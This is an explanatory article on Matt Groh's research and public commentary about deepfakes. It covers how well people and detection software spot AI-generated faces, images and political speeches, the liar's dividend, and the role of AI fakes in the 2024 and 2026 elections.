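# Matt Groh's public commentary on deepfakes, elections and synthetic media

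## Who is Matt Groh, and what has he said about deepfakes in public?

Matt Groh is a computational social scientist who studies how well people can tell real photographs, recordings and videos from those made or altered by artificial intelligence (AI). He teaches at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management and was previously a doctoral researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Between 2022 and 2026 he explained the subject to a wider public in a podcast, a museum course, an expert workshop and several magazine articles. Most of these concern deepfakes, realistic fakes in which AI makes a person appear to do or say something they didn't.

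Groh's faculty profile, Kellogg School of Management's *Matthew Groh*, lists a 2010 economics degree from Middlebury College and a master's degree (2019) and doctorate (2023) in media arts and sciences from MIT. At MIT's Media Lab, he belonged to the Affective Computing group, which works on computers that recognise and respond to human emotion. He joined Kellogg in 2023 and has held a courtesy appointment in Northwestern's computer science department since 2024.

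Groh sees deepfakes as part of a broader question about how to divide work between people and machines. When Kellogg School of Management (2023) asked its new faculty what inspired their research, he answered that AI systems had begun to outdo human experts at particular tasks, yet often failed by "making mistakes no human would make". He reasoned that if people and machines err in different ways, they may do better together than either does alone. He has pursued the same idea in medicine. Kellogg Insight's *Matthew Groh*, his page in the school's research magazine, includes a study in which AI assistance made doctors more accurate at diagnosing skin diseases but left them less accurate on dark skin than on light.

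Much of his evidence on deepfakes comes from public online quizzes. He described the first one to Sarah Vitak in *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*, a 2022 episode of a *Scientific American* podcast. Paying participants quickly becomes expensive, so after a paid pilot his team opened the test to anyone online, and about 1,000 people a month visited. At first, visitors saw two videos side by side and picked the fake; in a harder version, they judged one video at a time. A second "Detect Fakes" site, at Kellogg, was running by March 2024, when the University of Miami (2024) recommended it to readers who wanted to test themselves. A later experiment with still images drew more than 50,000 participants, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025). These samples are very large for this kind of work, but the participants selected themselves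 and expected to see fakes, whereas people scrolling through a news feed usually don't.

### What Groh means by a deepfake

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. The Dana Center's *Activity Story* reports that Groh began with this term when he taught "Make-A-Fake", an evening course at the MIT Museum, and that his examples included cover letters, news articles and pictures. (The Dana Center was a neuroscience-and-society project then being planned at the museum.) Deepfakes were a subgroup of synthetic media. On the podcast, he had defined a deepfake as a video in which a neural network, a program that learns patterns from many examples, has altered a person's face so that the person seems to do or say something they did not.

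That narrow definition excludes cloned voices. It also excludes pictures that a program such as Midjourney generates from a written description, because they do not alter a recording of a face. Usage has since widened, and Kellogg Insight calls Groh a "deepfake expert" in an article entirely about generated still images. His 2022 comments on deepfakes concerned altered faces in video, so they do not necessarily apply to the image generators he discussed in 2025.

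In the museum course he taught three ways of manipulating a face:

- Lip syncing changes the mouth in a recording, so that the person appears to speak words they never spoke.
- Face swapping puts a different person's face into the recording. The original performance stays and the identity changes.
- Head puppetry replaces the entire head. In technical writing the term usually means that one person's movements and expressions drive a synthetic version of someone else's head, hence the puppet.

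Groh introduced deepfakes with a clip from *America's Got Talent* in which Elvis Presley, who died in 1977, seemed to sing on stage with the show's hosts as his backing singers.

Since all three techniques work on faces, Groh sees a possible advantage for human viewers. In Dana Center's *In Conversation*, an interview he gave after the course, he hypothesised that the fusiform face area, a brain region that specialises in faces, "might" equip people well to recognise deepfakes. He added that context also helps, because a viewer can ask whether this public figure would say such a thing, why now, and to what end. Any advantage from the brain region would depend on the kind of fake. Groh said deepfakes were "right now" all about faces, but skill with faces would not help a viewer judge a generated picture of a burning building.

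### The Tom Cruise videos

In early 2021 a TikTok deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise performing a magic trick went viral. It was one of a series by the visual-effects artist Chris Umé. Groh discussed the series on the podcast, in the museum course and at a workshop in 2024, and said each time that these were not typical deepfakes.

Umé began with an actor who already resembled Cruise and could imitate him, so the body, voice and gestures needed little help from a computer. Groh told his class that Umé then spent two and a half months feeding videos and images of the real Cruise to an AI tool, until it could lay a convincing version of the star's face over the impersonator's. Finally, Umé went through individual frames by hand and removed the flaws the algorithm had left. Vitak says this took about 24 hours for each 30-second clip. That figure comes from her narration, not Groh's quoted remarks,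 but his own account agrees with it. In his slides for the 2024 workshop, *Countering AI Generated Disinformation on Social Media*, Groh listed a visual-effects studio, a look-alike actor and a face-swapping algorithm behind the videos, and credited them to "human artists making creative use of AI".

According to the Dana Center, Groh told the class that AI video tools need an average of 200,000 "attempts or tweaks" before they produce realistic fakes. He was probably referring to training steps, the small automatic adjustments by which a neural network learns. A computer makes these adjustments unattended, so the figure is a poor measure of human effort.

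The most famous deepfake of its day was poor evidence of what an ordinary person with an app could do, because many of the usual flaws would have shown without the actor and the repairs made by hand. But a government or a well-funded campaign can hire its own effects artists. The video tools of those years also required the labour that Groh described. By 2026 he could ask ChatGPT for pictures of a man on stage with a guitar beside Bruce Springsteen, or on a tennis court with Federer and Nadal, and the results looked convincing at first glance. Misplaced inlays on the guitar's neck and oddly warped racket strings showed him they were fake, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026).

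### The public record from 2022 to 2026

The podcast is the earliest of these statements and one of the fullest. Vitak, who narrates it, discloses that she had worked at the Media Lab and knew Groh. Asked whether an AI could detect what another AI had made, he replied, "The answer is kind of yes but kind of no." He explained that chess and Go have tight constraints, whereas people in a video walk around, turn their heads and share the frame with others. He also objected to detection programs that give viewers only a percentage. He wanted software that could give reasons, much as two people discussing a suspicious clip would point to the eyes and argue about them. Vitak describes him as "relatively optimistic" about flagging deepfakes and about how much influence fakes of false events will have. His closing remarks, that sight is only one of the ways people work out what is real, fit that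 description.

Also in 2022, he appeared at an election misinformation symposium with D'Angelo Gore, a staff writer at FactCheck.org. Talia Stroud and the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin hosted it. MIT Media Lab's notice, *Election Misinformation Symposium*, lists the topic as fact-checking and deepfake detection. It shows that he was addressing elections by then, but it quotes neither speaker and doesn't describe Groh's views on elections.

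The museum course followed, on three Monday evenings in February. The Dana Center gives no year, but it must have been 2023, because the class discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, and Groh was still a doctoral candidate, a status he held until 2023. Fifteen people filled the course. They made their own fakes with free online tools, then tried to tell fakes from authentic clips. One woman who worked in technology noticed that the shadows fell on the wrong side of a man's face, but many others were stumped, even after Groh's instruction.

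The two accounts of the course differ in value as evidence. The interview is in Groh's own words and contains his plainest statement of purpose, which was to show people why they need not be "as scared of misinformation as the media narrative often suggests". One student, a retired hotel manager named Bill, told the group that he was much more afraid than he had been three weeks earlier, because he had seen how easily the tools worked. Groh said this surprised him. It is only one student's reaction, but it is the opposite of what the course was meant to achieve, and it is to Groh's credit that he volunteered it.

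The other account, the *Activity Story*, mixes quotation, paraphrase and the writer's own commentary, and it is not always clear which is which. For instance, it predicts that viewers will find it "virtually impossible" in the near future to tell deepfakes from authentic material, but it neither puts the sentence in quotation marks nor attributes it to Groh. The prediction may reflect something he told the class, but it is hard to reconcile with his later statements and is not safe to quote as his view.

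In April 2024 Groh spoke at an online workshop on countering disinformation held by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The organisers had received more than 100 proposals and chose 14, including his. He argued that schools and the public need generative AI literacy, his term for knowing what AI generators can and cannot produce. His own slides agree in substance with the direct quotations in Frueh's *Brainstorming Solutions to Disinformation* (2024) and the paraphrase in the National Academies' official proceedings, *Evolving Technological, Legal, and Social Solutions to Counter Online Disinformation* (2024). The slides alone include his qualification that generators could then produce photorealistic pictures only in some settings, such as a professional portrait, and still struggled with a group of friends eating pizza.

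His research appeared in print the same year in forms that general readers could use. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), which lists Groh last of five authors, marks up sample images to show their flaws, such as a doctor's stethoscope whose two earpieces had merged. MIT Media Lab's *How to Spot Political Deepfakes* describes a separate study that tested people on 32 short political speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

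His most recent statements come mainly from *Kellogg Insight*. In May 2025 he told the magazine that most AI images were not photorealistic and that people were more anxious about a flood of disinformation than the technology warranted. "I don't see a deluge of photorealistic images happening in 2025," he said, though he did expect a deluge of "AI slop", meaning cheap and obviously artificial material. The next month the US public radio programme *Marketplace* covered the same research. The episode note, *A test to weed out AI-generated deepfake images* (2025), reports that the presenter Nova Safo took the Northwestern test and got five images out of six right, but it does not quote Groh.

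In August 2026, *Kellogg Insight* reported on a half-hour lesson Groh had given to 32 US intelligence analysts, who became better at the task. "We're not doomed not to be able to tell real from fake," he told the magazine. But he said that once people cannot tell the difference at all, they can no longer trust any visual medium. Both articles quote him directly and at some length, so they are good evidence of his views. They are weaker evidence of whether those views are right, because his employer publishes the magazine and neither article quotes a researcher from outside his team.

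Groh thinks people are imperfect judges of synthetic media but do clearly better than chance, and that they improve with time, attention and practice. He does not expect software alone to settle whether something is fake, and would prefer programs that explain their reasons to a person who then decides. He has repeatedly thought public alarm was out of proportion to what generators could do at the time. He would like rules on when creators must disclose that an image is fake, but said in 2026 that without them "people need to build this skill themselves".

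## Can people spot deepfakes, and can software do it for them?

When Vitak asked Groh in 2022 whether AI can catch AI-made fakes, he answered "kind of yes but kind of no", partly because a video can vary so much more than a chessboard. He could also draw on an experiment that he and his colleagues had just published in the journal PNAS, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), in which 15,016 people tried to tell deepfakes from authentic videos. Detection software estimates how likely a piece of media is to be fake. The leading program of the time was about as accurate as ordinary people but made different mistakes.

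### People against the best software of 2020

Participants who saw two videos side by side picked the deepfake about 80% of the time. Judging a single video is harder because there is nothing to compare it with, and individuals scored between 66% and 72%. The software got 80% of those videos right. According to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a separate study of deepfake detection, 9,492 people took the single-video test, which leaves about 5,500 for the pairs. Most participants were unpaid visitors to Groh's website. His team paid another 304, who judged twenty videos each and averaged 66%. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes that result as above chance but "not particularly high".

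Groh thought it made more sense to compare the software with a crowd, since a platform deciding what to flag can pool many people's judgments. Pooling cancels out mistakes peculiar to one person. The crowd's accuracy was very close to the software's.

Everyone in these tests knew that some of the videos were fake. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who had not been looking for deepfakes scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The two studies differed in other ways, so the warning may not explain the whole 15-point gap, but 66% is probably too high an estimate of how well people spot deepfakes they aren't expecting.

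The same program is better known for a much lower score. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, offered $1 million in prizes for detection software, and the winner classified only 65% of the videos correctly. Groh observed that this isn't far from 50–50 on a yes-or-no question. Much of the low score is due to how Meta ran the contest. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) describes how the company collected footage of 3,426 paid actors in varied settings and used it to build a public collection of deepfakes. Meta then scored thousands of submissions on videos that no entrant had seen. A detector learns whatever differences separate fakes from real videos in its training examples. Some of those differences are specific to certain cameras, actors or face-swapping programs, and they stop helping when these change.

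Software for detecting fake images has the same weakness. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), with Groh as senior author, reviews tests in which cropping and compressing an image brought detectors close to random guessing. Social media sites routinely do both. Detectors trained to catch images from one family of generators also tended to miss images from the family that replaced it.

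The winning program scored 65% on Meta's hidden videos and 80% on the videos in Groh's single-video test, so how it compares with people depends on which score is used. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), an engineering review with a passage on deepfakes, reports that 82% of participants beat the program. That figure compares people who chose between two videos with the program's 65% score, which it earned on the harder task of judging one video at a time. When both judged single videos, the program did better than the average person.

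### Different mistakes

People and the software did better on different kinds of video, which the averages don't show. The software did somewhat better on blurry, dark and grainy clips. Groh said this was because people look for anything unusual in a face, and in bad footage everything looks unusual, whereas the program can still pick up traces of manipulation in the pixels. People did better on videos with several people in them, probably because the program had learned from videos that each showed one person.

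The software did worst on two deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un making provocative statements, rating both as very unlikely to be fake. More than half of the human viewers recognised them, since they could consider whether the leader would say such a thing. The software had no practice at this from Meta's contest, because the videos showed unknown actors saying nothing important. Groh called the two fakes obvious, then corrected himself to "obvious to a lot of people". The correction was needed because "over 50 percent" means a large minority may have been fooled. This evidence also comes from only two clips.

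Other researchers have found the same pattern with more material. *Deepfake detection* (2020) tested people and two detection programs on the same 120 videos, half of them fake, and the programs did poorly on deepfakes that people found very easy to spot. In *Is this real?*, software clearly beat people on still images of faces, where people were guessing. People did better than software on videos, perhaps because movement gives viewers more clues.

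If people and software fail on different items, each should be able to correct the other. Groh's team tested this by showing participants the program's prediction and letting them change their answers. Average accuracy rose to 73%, clearly better than people managed alone. That figure lies between the program's own two scores, so whether it is better than the software alone depends on which score is used.

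People did better when the program was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than they would have without it. Groh blamed the bare percentage. Someone who suspects a fake and then sees "2 percent likelihood" can't tell what the number is based on and may defer to it. This would do the most harm with the Putin and Kim clips, because a viewer who had correctly spotted the fake would see a near-zero probability and might abandon the right answer.

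Groh has therefore asked for software that gives reasons. Hany Farid, who specialises in digital forensics (examining files for traces of tampering), has asked for the same thing, based on his experience as an expert witness. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he explained that he names the specific artifact, the flaw left by the process that made the fake, and shows a judge that it is there, rather than just citing a computer's verdict. He also wanted very few false positives, meaning real recordings wrongly judged to be fake, because people soon ignore frequent false alarms. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, cite experiments in which explanations helped people detect deepfakes. But explanations can also be wrong, and a fluent wrong one might sway people more than a bare percentage does.

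### The 2025 image study

Groh's next large experiment used generated pictures rather than altered faces. His team gathered 149 real photographs from the internet and checked where each came from. They used Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion to make more than 3,000 images of similar scenes, and kept the 450 that looked most like photographs. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments about these images and a further batch added in June.

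Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% for the most convincing fake to 99% for the least convincing, while the highest accuracy for any photograph was 92%. Real photographs contain nothing that proves they are real in the way a sixth finger can prove a picture is fake.

The 76% figure slightly understates how well people did on the full set. The researchers wanted to study ambiguous cases, so they left out every image that people judged correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 fakes and four photographs. Putting the fakes back would raise the figure by two or three percentage points. People also did better than chance. Of the 15,205 who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or ten of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

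The press gave a higher figure than the paper's 76% and 74%. Kellogg Insight reported that people could tell real from fake in "about five out of every six images", or 83%, and Marketplace treated five out of six as the average score. The most likely source is another figure in the paper. With enough time to look, participants did no better than chance on 17% of the AI images, which means they beat chance on the other 83%. If so, five in six is the share of AI images on which people did better than guessing, not the share of answers they got right.

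In the same article, Groh described it more accurately as "halfway between random guessing and perfect identification". He said this was very much in line with other experiments, but that is true of only some of them. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people, who scored below 50% on images and never above 60% on other media. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online quiz much like Groh's and found that 62% were correct. Studies of cloned voices come closer to his figure. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed twelve such studies and found that many reported accuracy of between 60% and 80%, though some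 reported far lower.

After each participant's fifth image, the website set a random limit on how long each new image stayed on screen. Participants correctly identified 72% of the AI images when they had one second, 77% with five seconds, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% between one and five seconds, then levelled off. For some images, the extra time changed the majority verdict. For example, 27% of participants identified one fake correctly at one second, but 70% did at twenty.

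Viewing times were assigned at random, so the longer look very likely caused the difference. Groh called looking longer "a simple intervention that anyone can use". Knowing when to use it is harder, because his participants had a reason to inspect every picture, while someone scrolling through a feed has to suspect an image before giving it ten seconds. Distraction may matter less than expected. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people listen to newsreaders' cloned voices while doing a light memory task, and the task did not generally reduce their accuracy.

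**Picking the best fakes.** The researchers kept only the most realistic images, which made their test harder than one using a random sample of AI output. To measure the difference, they reran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images at least eleven times each and used all 482 results. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the unpicked ones. The effect was largest for images that people had judged correctly only 30% to 50% of the time, where accuracy on the new versions was 31 percentage points higher.

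This supports Groh's point that most AI images of that period did not pass for photographs. It is less reassuring about deliberate deception, because a propagandist also makes a dozen versions and posts the best one. Accuracy on hand-picked images is therefore more relevant to that threat.

Marketplace also concluded that people are "getting better" at telling real from fake. The study cannot show this because it tested people in a single year, on images from that year's generators. The gains it found came from looking longer at an image or getting used to the quiz. Showing a trend would require comparable tests on successive generations of images, and the results of such tests suggest that people are getting worse.

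### Groh, Farid and the generators of 2026

In August 2026 Groh was still telling people that they were "not doomed". A month earlier, Hany Farid had given the opposite message. WBUR introduced him as the world's leading expert at spotting deepfakes, but he said in its interview, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video. In June he had predicted in The New York Times' *Hany Farid is struggling to prove what's real* that within a year or two "our whole visual system will be utterly useless".

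Groh and Farid are partly talking about different things. Groh had just given intelligence analysts a lesson and seen them improve, so his claim is about what people can learn. Farid was describing what anyone, including himself, can tell by looking. Both have a stake in whether people can spot deepfakes, since Groh develops training and Farid's company, GetReal, sells detection software.

The research group Epoch AI offers the clearest comparison over time for still images. US adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, according to Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. That is barely better than guessing, so Groh's 76% describes only what people could do in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that people often do no better than chance at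 spotting deepfakes.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) is more encouraging. Young adults correctly identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. They spotted 88.9% of the portraits made with Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4% of those made with ChatGPT-4o. Both generators have since been superseded, so the results are weak evidence of how well people can spot the newest AI portraits.

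Fakes used to be easier to spot in video, and altered faces may still be. Chen and Goh showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 short clips of public figures, taken from YouTube and similar sources. Any fakes were deepfakes as Groh defined the term in 2022. Participants judged 76% of the clips correctly overall, 79% of the real ones and 72% of the deepfakes. They were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real clips, even though they were less accurate on the deepfakes.

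Fully generated video is harder. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers each judged nearly 18,000 clips, most of them from nine sources of generated video. They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated clips and 71.9% on real ones. They could also answer "uncertain," which never counted as correct, so the scoring was a little harsher than in a two-choice test. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) tested 87 people on clips from generators that included Google's Veo 3. The participants were also right 60% of the time overall. They caught 79% of the clips that a program had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. The 43% figure comes from six videos, because the 18 AI clips were split evenly among three techniques.

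The measurements fit Farid's view better on what untrained viewers can see in the newest material. But people still catch most of some kinds of fake, so "utterly useless" is not yet justified, and the measurements don't show how far training can help.

An accuracy of 60% is also less useful in daily life than in a test because of the base rate, the share of fakes among everything a person sees. The reviewers of the crisis videos wrongly called 22.8% of the real clips generated. If they watched 1,000 clips, of which 50 were fake, they would flag about 30 fakes and 217 real clips, so about seven out of eight flagged clips would be real. If half the clips were fake, nearly three-quarters of the flagged clips would be fake. Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, but no single share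 can hold for every feed.

In the portrait study, the best vision-language models (general-purpose AI systems that accept images as well as text) were more accurate than the young adults, although the young adults had a better sense of when they might be wrong. In 2022, by contrast, Groh's crowds could match the best detector. Software still doesn't catch every deepfake. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) introduces the interview with Farid by noting that deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools he built.

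Farid still thinks he can solve almost any case if he has time. UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) reproduces his lecture from the June profile, in which he described methods that check a speaker's mannerisms, voice and the slight changes in skin colour as the heart pumps blood through the face. But each investigation is slow, and he told his students that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." He put the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds.

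## Does Groh think deepfakes threaten elections and trust in real recordings?

Groh thinks prominent politicians can usually defend themselves against a deepfake if they can reach the public quickly. He also thinks the doubt deepfakes create could make people more careful viewers. But by 2026, he was warning of a point where nobody could trust pictures or video.

When a student in his museum course asked about the dangers of deepfakes, Groh described one from the war in Ukraine that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky resigning and surrendering to Russia. Twenty minutes later, Zelensky put out a video denying it, according to Groh's account in the Dana Center write-up. Groh said world leaders "can get ahead of this kind of thing very quickly" because they have access to the media. But he thought the situation would have been very different if Ukraine had lost control of its social media account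 and Russia had dominated the country's media.

Zelensky was unusually well placed to reply because the fake was about his own decision to resign, so he could disprove it by appearing on camera and staying in office. Most political fakes would be harder to answer. If a fake recording has a candidate insulting voters at a private dinner last year, she can only deny it, as a guilty candidate would. Fewer reporters would cover a local candidate's denial, so it may never reach the people who heard the fake.

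Deepfakes sent by private message or phone call are also hard to rebut, because there is no public post to reply to. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, an NPR report, says that a Democratic consultant commissioned the call and claimed he was trying to raise the alarm about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and he faced criminal charges in New Hampshire. Even a US president, who has better access to the media than almost anyone, has to deny such a call publicly and hope the denial reaches the people who got it.

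Groh's argument also depends on how quickly a fake is answered. A twenty-minute response is fast for a government, but Farid estimates that a false post can do its damage in that time. A fake released on the eve of a vote only has to go unanswered until the polls close. Farid told NPR that the nightmare for 2024 was a "bombshell" fake released just before the election, on election day or the day after.

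### Fake speeches in text, sound and video

Groh has tested how well people recognise fake political speeches, including ones they can only hear. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 paid participants for *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022). They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient hypothesis after seeing the results. *Nature Communications* published the final version in 2024.

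Most of the experiments used 32 short speeches by Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fake. To make the first fakes, the team wrote scripts, hired impersonators to read them, and lip-synced real footage of the presidents to the recordings. They later improved the visuals and made a second set of fakes, using ElevenLabs software to clone the presidents' voices.

The table gives results from three of the experiments. In the first and third, participants judged whether each speech was real. In the fifth, 200 people who had not been warned about fakes wrote down what came to mind, and the researchers counted how often they expressed suspicion.

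| | Correct answers, impersonators' voices (experiment 1) | Correct answers, cloned voices (experiment 3) | Fakes people suspected unprompted (experiment 5) | Real speeches people suspected unprompted (experiment 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13% | 9% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32% | 6% |

People were better at telling real from fake when they could see and hear more. This runs against a common fear that fake video is more dangerous than fake text because people believe what they see. With only a transcript, participants had to judge whether the words sounded like Biden or Trump, and they did little better than guessing. Sound and lip movements gave them more chances to notice a flaw.

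The type of voice made a big difference to how often people caught the fakes. The second experiment gives the fairest comparison, because its 302 participants watched fakes of the same speeches with both kinds of voice. They caught 83% of the fakes voiced by an impersonator and 72% of those with a cloned voice. The clones were made with 2023 software, so newer ones are probably harder to catch.

Better pictures may also make a false voice more convincing. In the fourth experiment, the researchers took real speeches and replaced the president's voice with an impersonator's in half of the trials. Participants thought they were hearing an actor 55% of the time when they had only the sound, but 45% when they also saw the genuine footage. In the other experiments, video helped people partly because the fake video had flaws, so it should help less as those flaws disappear.

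The cloned audio in the fifth experiment is the closest match to the Biden robocall, because participants, like the voters, had no warning that they might hear a fake. They voiced suspicion about only 13% of those clips, hardly more than the 9% for real recordings. The robocall was odd in a way the clips weren't, though, because a president doesn't normally phone people to ask them not to vote. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They also argue that a hired impersonator could have made the recording about as easily. That may be true, but Groh's results suggest that listeners would have been more likely to notice the impersonator.

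None of these experiments measured votes. Groh and colleagues caution that people's ability to tell true from false is different from what they end up believing, and a voter who was fooled by the fake Biden might still have voted. A fake can also do harm after people recognise it. Cailin O'Connor, who studies knowledge and belief at the University of California, Irvine, says in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) that viewers who see a politician doing something bad in an ad may keep their negative feelings even if they know the ad is synthetic.

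### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also give someone caught on a real recording, such as a politician, an excuse to claim that AI made it. The claim sounds more plausible as fakes become more common. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, a term Groh traced to a 2018 paper when he explained it to his class.

Groh accepted that people might come to doubt everything more, but argued that this could be good. Viewers might think, "I'm going to spend time thinking critically about everything I see," rather than decide to believe nothing. He conceded that not everyone would always do so, but he expected habits to change once faking a video became as easy as telling a lie.

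Whether he is right depends on what people do with their doubts. Suppose someone examines 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, and matches the average accuracy that Kellogg Insight gave for Groh's image study, 76% on fakes and 74% on real photographs.

- Of the 50 fakes, the viewer catches 38 and misses 12.
- Of the 950 real images, the viewer accepts 703 and wrongly calls 247 fake.

Only 13% of the 285 images that the viewer calls fake really are, about the same share as with the crisis videos. The viewer makes 259mistakes, whereas someone who believed every image would make 50. Doubt does more harm than good if the viewer goes no further, and each real photograph that people dismiss helps liars. Doubt is much more useful if it leads the viewer to check where an image came from, because there are then 285 images to look into rather than 1,000, and they include most of the fakes. Groh's reply works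 for people who make that check. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant vigilance becomes "tiring" and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

The calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same when fakes are rare. The third speech experiment partly tested this. Its 1,006 participants judged 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fake, and didn't know how many to expect. Those who saw only 4 fakes were 5.8 percentage points more accurate on fakes and 7.2 points less accurate on real speeches. These changes are modest, and the lower accuracy on real speeches would add to the false alarms. But 4 fakes in 20 is a much higher share than 50 in 1,000, and these participants were all looking for fakes.

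People who aren't looking for fakes make different mistakes. At the rates for video in the fifth experiment, someone watching 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake, would suspect about 16 of the fakes and 57 of the real clips. That is many fewer real clips than someone looking for fakes would suspect, but 34 fakes get through. The true numbers of suspected clips could be higher, since people may have doubts they don't write down. This gives Groh some reason to want people to be more doubtful than they usually are when they watch videos.

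Making people more suspicious is not enough, however. Participants in the fifth experiment who first saw an obvious deepfake expressed suspicion of real speeches 6.3 percentage points more often. They also expressed suspicion of fakes 7.4 points more often, though that increase was statistically uncertain. Among the same 1,000 clips, these changes would mean about 4 more fakes caught and 60 more real clips doubted. In 2026 Groh told Kellogg Insight that training which makes people doubt real photographs is "just leading everyone to think everything's fake". His own lesson for intelligence analysts mainly reduced false positives.

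In the second experiment, the real video that people found hardest to recognise as real was of Barack Obama talking to the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev, caught by a live microphone. This is only one clip, but it is also worrying, because the liar's dividend would matter most for recordings like this. Unguarded remarks are the kind that politicians most want to disown, and they sound least like a normal speech.

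There is little evidence that the excuse works in practice. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) accept that the risk is real and cite limited evidence that politicians can benefit from such denials. But they say research has not shown widespread success in changing major political stories this way. Politicians denied true reports long before AI, and they think a denial's success depends mainly on whether the public already trusts the person making it. They also describe a small German experiment in which seeing one short deepfake lowered people's trust in all types of media, even after they learned it was fake. Nobody yet knows whether that effect lasts.

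Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's law and AI initiative, is more worried, and considers the dismissal of real media a greater harm than people falling for fakes. Voters may struggle to judge claims that a recording is fake. In a 2026 Minnesota Senate race, the candidate Peggy Flanagan called an attack ad against her a deepfake, and WJR (2026), a Detroit radio station, presents the ad as an example of AI use. But Cliff Lampe, a University of Michigan professor, told the station that a politician caught on real video could say the same thing.

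### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Evidence from elections so far mostly supports Groh's view that the alarm was excessive. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

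Fakes made without AI were also more common. The Knight First Amendment Institute article cites a count of misinformation about the US election in which they outnumbered AI-generated fakes by seven to one. In India, someone edited a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to remove the word "not", so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

A collection like this includes only the fakes that somebody noticed and recorded. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that four such databases had fewer than 100 examples each a few months before the presidential election. Even a broader one with almost 500 was "nowhere near representative". Private calls and messages are especially likely to be missing, so the 78 cases are weak evidence about the fakes that are hardest to rebut.

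Simon and Altay explain why even convincing fakes may change few votes. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. Party loyalty and social background matter far more. The Biden call differed because it tried to keep voters at home and came during a primary, when party loyalty is less of a guide. Simon and Altay also cite an eight-month advertising experiment on two million voters that did find small effects on turnout, and a small effect could decide a close local race.

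Farid agrees that AI fakes didn't change the result in 2024, but he thinks they "impacted people's thinking". He told Michigan Public's NPR reporter that he had been more worried about "death by a thousand cuts" than a single bombshell, and that people "just started to give up" as the information around them got worse. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but counting deceptive fakes can't refute it, because many of the images he had in mind were memes that nobody was supposed to mistake for photographs.

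The November 2026 US midterms involved much more AI. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads that campaigns and other groups had made or enhanced with AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total, which implies that 2024 spending was at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

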